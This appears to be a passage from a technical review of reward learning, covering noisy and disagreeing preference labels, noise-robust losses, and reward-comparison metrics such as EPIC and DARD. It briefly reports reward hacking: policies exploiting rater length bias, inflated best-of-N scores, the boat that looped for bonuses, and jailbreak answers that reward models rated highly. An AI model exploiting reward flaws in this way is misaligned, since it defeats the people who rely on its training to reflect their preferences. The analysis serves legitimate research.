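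Reward models also average over similar pairs, so raters' slips can partly cancel even when each pair has only one label. Pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality are harmless, because raters split about evenly on them and the reward model correctly learns that their scores should be close.

When raters share a bias, however, adding more raters can make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose raters tend to favor longer responses, and the worse response is longer, so each rater has only a 40 percent chance of choosing the better one. The majority of three raters is then right 35 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 raters only 2 percent of the time.

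Xing writes this as a formula for the log odds, meaning the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better A would seem after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and $\eta$ is a bias unrelated to it, such as a preference for longer responses. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that $\beta$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0. More labels make the estimate of the whole right-hand side more precise, but they don't separate $\Delta$ from $\eta$. A policy trained on these labels may then learn to exploit the bias.

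### Is disagreement error or information?

Developers have usually treated disagreement as error. For example, Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with large disagreements from HelpSteer3-Preference, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that some raters had missed something important.

Zhang and colleagues object that this discards real preferences. They trained reward models in the standard way and found that the size of the reward gap identified contested pairs slightly worse than chance. The models scored one response above the other by about as much when raters were divided as when they agreed, so a policy trained on them would learn one group's preferences. Fang, Han and colleagues keep the split as the label in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), so that a three-to-one vote becomes 0.75. But they point out that the standard model can express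 disagreement only as a smaller reward gap. It learns the same gap of zero for two responses that everybody finds equal and for two that each have strong supporters.

Kraus and Kroll think the task determines how much of the disagreement between raters is error. Counting how often the name Susan appears in a document has one correct answer, so any disagreement is error. Deciding whether a text is sexist requires raters to draw on their own experience, so some disagreement is information. Tasks such as labelling images fall in between, because rules settle most cases but some pictures are ambiguous. Kraus and Kroll expect some plain mistakes even on subjective tasks, so not every label should be kept.

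Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels reflect no preference at all. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100, one person scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers argue that nobody has much reason to hold a view about a greeting, whereas the neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive, and the person's score depends on which comes to mind first. Of 44 cases in which a person had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, they classed 57 percent as like the greeting and 32 percent as like the Kanye West answer. Since they had selected these cases for being inconsistent, the percentages don't show how common either kind is in ordinary data.

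Ghafouri and colleagues also found that rater inconsistency can shift results in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

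Repeated judgments can help reconcile these positions by showing whether a rater's choice is stable. A stable choice that differs from other people's is probably information, although a rater who consistently misreads the instructions would produce the same pattern.

### When a difference is hard to see

Raters can also split evenly when the difference between two responses is large, if it is hard to notice. One answer might contain a serious factual error that takes ten minutes to check. Xing calls such a pair "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close". In the formula, $\Delta$ is large but $\beta$ is small. Ordinary comparison labels depend only on the product of the two, so collecting more of them can't distinguish a hidden difference from a small one.

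If raters pay more attention to some pairs than to others, the learned ranking can be wrong even when most raters choose correctly on every pair. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and raters judge each pair equally often.

| Pair | True gap | Attention ($\beta$) | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
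| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right in every comparison. But B beats C by a wide margin because the difference is easy to see, while A beats C only narrowly because A's advantage is hidden. In the Bradley–Terry model, a wider margin means a larger difference in quality, so the model wrongly ranks B above A, and extra labels do not correct this.

Xing looked for signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. If each model had a single score, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, even the best-fitting scores left 4.2 percent of the pattern unexplained, compared with 2.5 percent expected from sampling noise alone. Chance would produce an excess this large less than 1 percent of the time. The excess is small, though, and could also come from mixing votes by different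 people on different prompts.

Response times might help separate the two kinds of difficulty. In the task with the tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that the choices did not. Xing suggests that rating platforms record response times. It is less clear whether this works for text, because a rater who never notices a hidden flaw may also answer quickly.

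### Estimated noise rates of public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called Cleanlab to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Flagged labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
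| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

An error rate of 50 percent on two-way choices would mean the labels were no better than coin flips, so the figure for SHP, a dataset drawn from online forums, is hard to take literally. HH-RLHF, an early set of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic, is noisy by other measures too. Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only 63 percent of the time, and that the 50 people in the swapping experiment matched the dataset's labels 56 percent of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, 63 percent agreement means that 25 to 37 percent of labels would differ from a perfect model's choices, a little less than Cleanlab flagged.

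The figures may be high partly because Pan and colleagues work with reward models that learn to score each response separately. A good response can be rejected because the alternative was better, so a correct comparison can look like an error when each response is judged on its own.

Cleanlab also can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual opinion. Suppose 20 percent of raters consistently prefer short answers and everybody else prefers long ones. A model trained on all the labels will predict that the long answer wins, and Cleanlab may flag the minority's labels although nobody made a mistake. Deleting those labels would make the dataset look cleaner but remove that group's preferences from the reward. Cleanlab is also likely to miss biases that most raters share, because labels that favour a long but worse answer fit the pattern the model has learned.

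## What does noise do to a learned reward, and how can it be corrected?

Suppose careful raters would choose A over B 90 percent of the time, but random errors reverse a fifth of the recorded labels. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the comparisons in the dataset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90 percent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2, and a 74 percent win rate to a gap of 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the gap is less than half its true size.

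For any flip rate $e$ and true preference $p$, the share in the data is

$$p' = e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

Flips pull every share towards 50 percent, but the majority preference stays the same as long as the flip rate $e$ is below one half. Large reward gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. With 20 percent flips, a gap of 0.4 shrinks by about 40 percent and a gap of 4.6 by about 70 percent. At that flip rate, no gap can come out larger than 1.39, because even a unanimous preference looks like an 80–20 split.

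This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two responses that raters never compared directly. Suppose A's true reward is 4 above C's, B's is 3 above C's, and D's is halfway between B's and C's. Raters compare A with C, B with D, and D with C. The gap between A and C shrinks from 4 to 1.3. The gaps between B and D and between D and C each shrink from 1.5 to 0.8, which puts B 1.6 above C, so the model ranks B above A.

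Flips also make labels less informative. When a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped, finding the better response in a close pair takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

### Experiments with deliberate mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in Atari by making their synthetic rater choose the wrong clip at a fixed rate, which separated mistakes from differences in what raters wanted. Their human contractors had mislabelled between 5 and 10 percent of pairs. Error rates in that range made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, possibly because points are rare in that game and so few pairs of clips carry any information about the reward. The reward model in these runs made the usual assumption that 10 percent of answers are random, which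 is equivalent to an error rate of 5 percent, so the results show how well training copes with mistakes when it already allows for some.

Wu flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, the early Anthropic chatbot dataset, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The average reward gap between the two responses halved when 16 percent of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 33 percent for one with 2 billion. Accuracy changed little. The smaller model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points at 10 percent flips and was still above 61 percent at 30 percent. This is expected, because accuracy depends on which response scores higher and not on the size of the gap, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss a good deal of noise.

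Although the half-reversed labels contained no information, the scores of the reward models trained on them correlated with response length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. When Wu used these models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the picks scored no better than random ones under the clean reward model, yet the noisy models' own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

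The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu reversed 30 percent of labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest reward gaps or those with the smallest. Reversing the pairs with large gaps left most of the signal intact, but reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it. This test is harsher than real carelessness because Wu reversed every close pair, whereas raters who guess on close pairs still get about half of them right.

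### Errors that lean one way

Random flips weaken a preference, but errors that favour one kind of response can reverse it. Suppose A is short, B is long, and careful raters would choose A 70 percent of the time. If 40 percent of all labels flip at random, A still wins 54 percent of comparisons. But if 40 percent of the labels that should favour A go to B because it is longer, and none flip the other way, A's share falls to 42 percent and the reward model ranks B higher, even though only 28 percent of all labels are wrong.

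An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Bugs can have the same effect as biased raters. Wu describes a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months in UltraFeedback, a widely used AI-labeled dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Most tests of noise-resistant training still use random flips, but some recent ones do not. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test that reverses labels according to response length, which creates a bias towards shorter responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) fits a second model that predicts the chance of a flip from features of the pair, such as length. In the paper's experiments, this model clearly separated reversed labels from intact ones, but the researchers had created the flips themselves and so knew to include length. With real raters, a developer has to guess which features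 drive the errors.

### When raters want different things

Labels can mislead even if nobody makes a mistake, because a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60 of 100 raters gain 1 unit of reward from A over B and the other 40 lose 5. If everyone picks the response that is better for them, A wins 60 percent of comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.41 above B. Yet B is better on average by 1.4 units, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

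Some inconsistency in the raters' choices would help here. If each rater followed the Bradley–Terry formula, A's supporters would choose it only 73 percent of the time because they care little, while its opponents would almost never choose it. A's share would then be 44 percent, and the model would correctly rank B higher. But this works only when the supporters' preference is weak enough that they often choose against it. If A's supporters gained 3 units and its opponents lost 10, A would win 57 percent of comparisons even though it is worse by 2.2 units on average.

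*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model sees only the question and the answer, so a user's income is hidden context. Training on these users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but deprives poorer ones of information they badly need.

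They proved that standard fitting ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other options:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options, and an option compared with itself counts as one half. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any score to any option, and raters who compare all pairs equally often. Under those conditions, random flips can't change the ranking, because they move every Borda count towards one half by the same proportion.

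The order of two responses can therefore depend on a third. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 60 percent of the vote. B gets 40 percent against A but 100 percent against C, an average of 70 percent, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C in the dataset, it would rank A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport. In the example, the 60 who like A best could falsely rank B last, which would lower B's average to 40 percent and make A win. The researchers also show that fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average reward, which would give the right answer in the example. But this requires raters to use the scale in the same way, and they often don't.

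Real datasets rarely meet the conditions of the proof. A prompt usually has only one or a few compared pairs of responses, and the network estimates the other comparisons from similar prompts. The Borda result therefore describes the optimum of the loss function better than it predicts any particular reward model's ranking.

A more capable network does not solve the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and the second from preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as majorities that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A more detailed representation of the responses reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more of these conflicts. On three sets of real preferences, the total was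 often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### Losses that allow for flips

The simplest remedy for random flips is label smoothing. Let $L$ be the usual loss for a label and $L'$ the loss if the label were reversed. Label smoothing trains on

$$(1-e)\,L + e\,L'$$

as if each label were only partly true. This stops the reward model from becoming overconfident about a single label, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage. In the opening example, the data already show 74 percent instead of 90. Smoothing with $e = 0.2$ brings the target down to 64 percent, and the gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

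Another method subtracts the reversed loss:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

If the true label has loss $L$, this expression averages to exactly $L$ over random flips because the contributions of the wrong labels cancel. With enough data and the right $e$, the model recovers the true gap of 2.2. The denominator is zero at $e = 0.5$, where the labels contain no information.

The correction is sensitive to the assumed flip rate. If the developer assumes 30 percent when the real rate is 20 percent, the corrected preference in the example is 110 percent, so the best fit is an infinite reward gap. The corrected loss also has no lower bound, whereas the usual loss can't fall below zero. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so a large network that sees each pair only once can keep lowering it by becoming more confident about individual labels.

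Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derived a third loss:

$$-\log\big[(1-2e)\,P(A \succ B) + e\big]$$

(Their version differs by a constant that doesn't affect training.) With $e = 0.05$, this is the error allowance that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Wang and colleagues instead treat $e$ as a setting to tune. They also prove that a guess above the true flip rate is safe if every pair has one response that all careful raters would prefer. In that case, the method would be much easier to use than the subtraction. But if careful raters would split 90–10, an overestimate again leads to an infinite gap. The ranking would still be right, but the model would no longer show that some people disagree.

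The experiment compared the losses on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries, with 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels flipped. Each reward model chose the best of 20 responses from an imitation-trained model, and GPT-5 compared this choice with the imitation-trained model's default response. The table gives the average win rate over the two datasets and three flip rates.

| Loss | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
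|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.5% | 63.9% |
| Label smoothing | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| Subtracting the reversed loss | 75.7% | 65.9% |
| Tuned error allowance | 79.4% | 70.1% |

Label smoothing and subtraction barely improved on the standard loss, even with tuned settings. The error allowance helped most when noise was heavy. On Reddit summaries with 40 percent of labels flipped, it raised the Llama model's win rate from 69.1 to 77.5 percent. On UltraFeedback, with two larger models, the error allowance did best for both. Subtraction lowered one model's win rate from 68.9 to 63.6 percent and raised the other's from 54.3 to 63.9 percent, so its benefit seems hard to predict. An AI judge decided the wins and the results have no margins of error, but they suggest that the 2017 allowance, which later language-model training mostly dropped, was a good idea.

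### More labels per pair, or more pairs?

A developer with a fixed budget can collect several labels for each pair or one label for each of many pairs. If errors are random, labeling more pairs once usually teaches a reward model more. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the majority of three raters is wrong about 10 percent of the time. By the arithmetic behind the factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, three close pairs with one label each then contain about 1.7 times as much information as one close pair with a majority label. The three pairs also show the model a wider range of responses.

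Having several raters label the same pair is the only direct way to see how much they disagree on it. This is most useful on a sample of the training data, to measure the noise, and on test sets, where a wrong label lowers a good model's score.

The choice of pairs also matters. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on regret, the true reward lost by picking the response with the highest learned score. With no assumption about the raters, the bound grows with the cube root of the learned reward's squared error. If the best response wins clearly on nearly every prompt, the bound approaches the squared error itself, because a small error in the scores can't change which response comes first when the leader is far ahead. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 then gives a bound of about 0.001 instead of 0.1.

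Luo and colleagues take this as an argument for collecting clear preferences. But deleting close pairs from the dataset would not produce the same benefit, because the policy would still have to choose between similar responses, and the reward model would have had less training in telling them apart.

### Vote shares and graded answers

Fang and colleagues compared training on the share of votes for each response with training on the majority choice, and got mixed results. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref was more accurate on RewardBench with majority labels (75.9 percent) than with vote shares (71.7 percent). When the training data was HelpSteer3, vote shares did better (79.4 percent versus 77.7 percent). Majority labels also tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

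Asking raters how much better a response is adds information without adding raters. The usual ways to use these grades involve numbers that somebody has to choose, such as the margins and weights in HelpSteer2-Preference. Another common recipe sets the target to 95 percent for the strongest grade and 65 percent for the weakest. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn these numbers from the data instead. Their model divides the scale of reward gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries together with the reward. If $s$ is the gap between two responses and a grade covers the interval from $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$, the chance that a rater gives this grade is

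$$\sigma(\zeta_2 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a tie covers gaps from −1 to 1, "slightly better" covers 1 to 3, and "much better" covers everything above 3. For a true gap of 2, the model expects "slightly better" from 46 percent of raters, "much better" from 27 percent, a tie from 22 percent, and a preference for the other response from 5 percent. A rater who calls the gap a tie is then only mildly surprising, while one who calls the other response much better is very surprising and counts for more in the loss.

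On new data, the model's predicted grade was within one step of the rater's about 85 percent of the time, and the model matched or beat the hand-set recipes on benchmarks. The method doesn't need a flip rate, but it assumes that all raters draw the boundaries in the same places. If one rater's "slightly better" is another's "much better", the learned boundaries fit neither rater.

### Reward models that output a spread

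Because a single score can't show whether raters were divided, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the reward model to output a distribution of scores. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful and honest response, and others the response that better avoided helping with a harmful request. The labels don't record which instruction applied, but the model still gave a wide spread of scores to responses on which the two instructions conflict.

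This also made the reward model more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. Many jailbreaks work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness, and a standard reward model may score the harmful answer highly because it is helpful. When the researchers scored responses by the low end of the distribution, the reward model gave the higher score to such answers far less often.

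In the most common version, each response has a mean $r$ and a spread $s$, and the chance that raters prefer the first response is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons alone don't determine these numbers. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In practice, the learned means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little.

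Their solution is to add two absolute judgments, or anchors, for each response: whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. With the bars set at 0 and 1, a response that clears the low bar 84 percent of the time and the high bar 50 percent of the time has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If it clears the low bar only 60 percent of the time and the high bar still 50 percent, its mean is again 1 but its spread is about 4, which indicates that the response is divisive.

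With anchors, the MultiPref model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 73.2 percent to between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. The anchors came from strong existing reward models and AI judges, and some of the improvement probably comes from this extra information, which the models without anchors lacked, rather than from the spread. Best-of-N selection gives better evidence that the spread itself helps. Choosing responses by a pessimistic score, which subtracts part of the spread from the mean, gave better results according to a separate reward model. Anchors would have to come from people to show how much people disagree.

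### Removing suspicious labels

Filtering deletes labels that look wrong. The method of Pan and colleagues does this during training. It starts from the idea that similar responses should have similar ratings, and borrows its machinery from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost:

1. An existing language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together.
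2. The reward model predicts a score for every example in the batch.
3. The method calculates a cost for matching each recorded label to each prediction. The cost is high if the texts are far apart or if the label and the prediction disagree.
4. It finds the cheapest overall matching, but matches only a set share of the examples. Labels that don't fit any nearby prediction remain unmatched.
5. The reward model learns from the matched examples, and the process repeats.

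Pan and colleagues reversed some of the labels in three fairly clean datasets and tested on unaltered labels. The labels graded single responses as good or bad rather than comparing responses. On HelpSteer, the share of variation in the true labels that the model explained rose from 9 percent with ordinary training to 31 percent with their method. The best of 15 rival methods reached 28 percent, which is most of the same gain. On UltraFeedback, the share rose only from 40 to 46 percent. Policies trained on the filtered rewards also scored somewhat higher on safety tests, with one model going from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

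The best share of labels to keep was roughly one minus the flip rate, which the researchers knew because they had set it. They acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. Like Cleanlab, it may therefore miss a bias that most raters share, and might even delete the correct labels.

### What the remedies do to real disagreement

Correcting for label errors can do harm if the labels contain none. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A, 40 percent prefer B, and all of them report their preference correctly, but the developer believes that 20 percent of the labels are flipped. The table shows what each method would learn from these votes with unlimited data.

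| Method | Needs a flip rate? | Learned preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss on every vote | No | 60% |
| Label smoothing | Yes, though a rough guess will do | 56% |
| Subtracting the reversed loss | Yes, exactly | 67% |
| Error allowance set to 20% | Yes, or an upper limit | 67% |
| Error allowance set to 40%, to be safe | Yes, or an upper limit | 100% |
| Majority vote | No | 100% |
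| Filtering out 20% of labels, all from the minority | Yes, roughly | 75% |
| Mean and spread with anchors | No | 60%, plus a measure of disagreement |

Most corrections overstate the majority's preference because they treat some minority judgments as mistakes. Label smoothing understates it. If the 40 raters are the ones who lose 5 units from A, making the model more confident in A also makes the outcome worse. The standard loss preserves the split, but a policy trained to maximise the score will still favour A. A reward model that predicts a spread of rewards also makes the split visible, but the developer still has to decide whose preference should count.

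### Correcting a shared bias

None of these methods can detect a bias shared by all the labels. To detect one, a developer needs a second, more trustworthy source of labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers the case of many cheap AI labels and a few human ones. The standard approach uses examples with both kinds of label to measure the error that AI labels introduce into the training update, then subtracts it. On average, the corrected update matches the one human labels would have given. But its random error depends on the small human sample, and beyond a certain point adding AI labels no longer reduces it.

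Frankel and colleagues accept a little bias in exchange for less random error. They give the human correction a weight between 0 and 1, which is ideally

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the AI labels' bias, $n$ is the number of human labels in the batch, and $S$ is the variation in the human-label updates that the AI labels can't predict. If $B^2$ is 0.01 and $S$ is 1, the weight is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.9 with 900. With few human labels, the measured bias could easily be chance, so the method trusts it less. It estimates these quantities during training, and in tests with scarce human labels it did better than earlier methods that insist on removing all the bias.

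The same calculation would work for a large set of hurried ratings and a small set of careful ones, but it assumes that the careful ones are correct. If the careful raters share the hurried raters' preference for long answers, the measured bias is zero and the correction leaves that preference in place.

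## How can a learned reward be compared directly with the true one?

Researchers judged the learned rewards for Atari by training a policy on each and counting the points it scored. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that a bad score may come from failed training rather than a bad reward, while a good score can hide errors about states (situations the agent can be in) that the policy never reached. Suppose a user likes state A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, a policy following the same reward goes to C, which the user likes least.

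Training a policy is also slow, and running an untested one can be dangerous in medicine or driving. Kaufmann and colleagues describe off-policy evaluation, which uses recorded data to estimate how well a policy would have done without running it. But a low estimate doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. Comparing the two reward functions directly would leave the policy out.

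### Why subtraction fails

The simplest comparison, subtracting one reward from the other at every step and averaging the differences, can be misleading. Doubling every reward changes its values without changing which behaviour is best. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also point out in *STARC* that a very small reward and its negative have almost equal values but rank all policies in opposite orders.

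A change called potential shaping is harder to spot. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose an agent in state A or B can stay or move at each step. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in B, so the best policy is to go to B and stay there. Suppose also that B has a potential of 10, A has a potential of 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

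| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Opposite reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward leads to exactly the same behaviour as the true one. Starting from A, going to B and staying there earns a total of 10 under both, and going back and forth earns 5.3 under both. Yet the shaped reward differs from the true one by 5 per step on average, while the opposite reward, which the agent gets for being in A, differs by only 1.

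The totals agree because the added terms cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. Over an endless run, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and this amount is the same for every policy. If episodes end, the potential of the last state also remains, so the potential must be zero at every terminal state, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes.

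Ng, Harada and Russell (*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, 1999) proved that potential shaping never changes the best policy, and that any other kind of added reward can change it in some environment. They traced several well-known shaping failures to such additions. The bonuses for hitting targets in the boat race were harmful in this way, because the boat gained points on every circle. With potential shaping, it would have lost any points gained on one half of a circle during the other half.

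Two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how easy they are to learn from, as *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) points out for navigation tasks. Comparing the rewards directly can't detect this difference.

### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed a measure that ignores both rescaling and potential shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

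$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$ and subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$. Raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers both the reward for the step and the average reward for leaving $s$ by 1, so the two effects cancel. The last term removes any constant.

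In the two-state example, the average true reward for leaving either state is 0.5. Under the shaped reward, it is 5 for leaving A and −5 for leaving B. The step from A to B then has the same standard value under both:

$$\text{true: } 1 + 0.45 - 0.5 - 0.45 = 0.5 \qquad \text{shaped: } 10 - 4.5 - 5 - 0 = 0.5$$

The other three steps match too. Every step into B gets 0.5 and every step into A gets −0.5. The opposite reward produces the same numbers with the signs reversed.

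EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation $r$ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions, meaning steps from one state to the next. Gleave and colleagues call this choice the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward has no effect. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 between the true and shaped rewards ($r = 1$) and 1 between the true and opposite rewards ($r = -1$). A correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.32, and two uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71. Without the first stage, the true and shaped rewards would have a correlation of only 0.71 and a distance of 0.38.

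EPIC can also detect differences that the rollout method misses. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid. Both gave the same best route when every move went as planned, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. When the agent sometimes slipped sideways, one of the rewards made a detour worthwhile because the direct route ran beside a penalized "cliff".

### Does a small distance predict a good policy?

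Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured the distance from each learned reward to the true one, trained new policies on the learned reward, and scored those policies by their return under the true reward. They then trained policies on the same rewards in a second maze with the wall in a different place. All the learned rewards were trained on synthetic data. Returns closer to zero are better.

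| Source of reward | Distance (random moves) | Distance (random and expert moves) | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Exact reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, scoring states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, scoring states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
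| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances distinguished good learned rewards from bad ones, even in the second maze. The two policies trained alongside the demonstration-based rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the first maze, so judging the rewards by those scores would not have revealed the problem.

The last reward, Mirage, is designed to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot and expert moves almost never do, so Mirage looks nearly perfect when measured on either set of transitions alone. Combining the two sets reveals the error, because the expert gets past the wall and random moves then stray from the goal. A developer who doesn't already know where a reward is wrong has to guess which transitions to include.

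Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, here the true return lost by following the policy that is best under the learned reward. For environments with finitely many states and actions,

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward's numbers and $K$ depends on coverage. If a policy takes some transition up to ten times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, $K$ must be at least 10. The bound doesn't depend on how the environment works, so it also applies to new environments, provided that the chosen transitions cover what the policies do there. No training run in a single environment can offer that.

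However, the guarantee is loose. In the two-state example, with equal weight on the four steps, $K$ is 4 and the reward's root mean square is 0.71, so the bound is about 450 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 10 in that example, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.02, which requires a correlation above 0.999. The theorem shows that regret must vanish as the distance does, but it gives little information about a learned reward at a distance of 0.07.

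### Impossible transitions

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it may evaluate a home robot's reward for jumping from the kitchen to the bedroom in one step. A handwritten formula can give a sensible value for this step, but a learned reward was never trained on such steps, so its output is close to arbitrary.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). DARD keeps EPIC's correlation stage but replaces its randomly drawn states with states that a model of the environment predicts the agent could reach from $s$ or $s'$.

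The researchers tested both measures on a task in which an agent must avoid bouncing balls. A reward network trained on exact labels led to a policy as good as one trained on a shaped version of the true reward. The network's distance from the true reward was 0.03 under DARD but 0.69 under EPIC, almost as far as an unrelated reward. The researchers had chosen inputs for the network that would make it fail on impossible steps. On a robot-arm task, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. Its distance was 0.17 for the reward learned from comparisons and 0.18 for the one learned from exact labels, although their policies earned 33 and 82 points. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.06 and 0.05 differed little despite the large gap in points.

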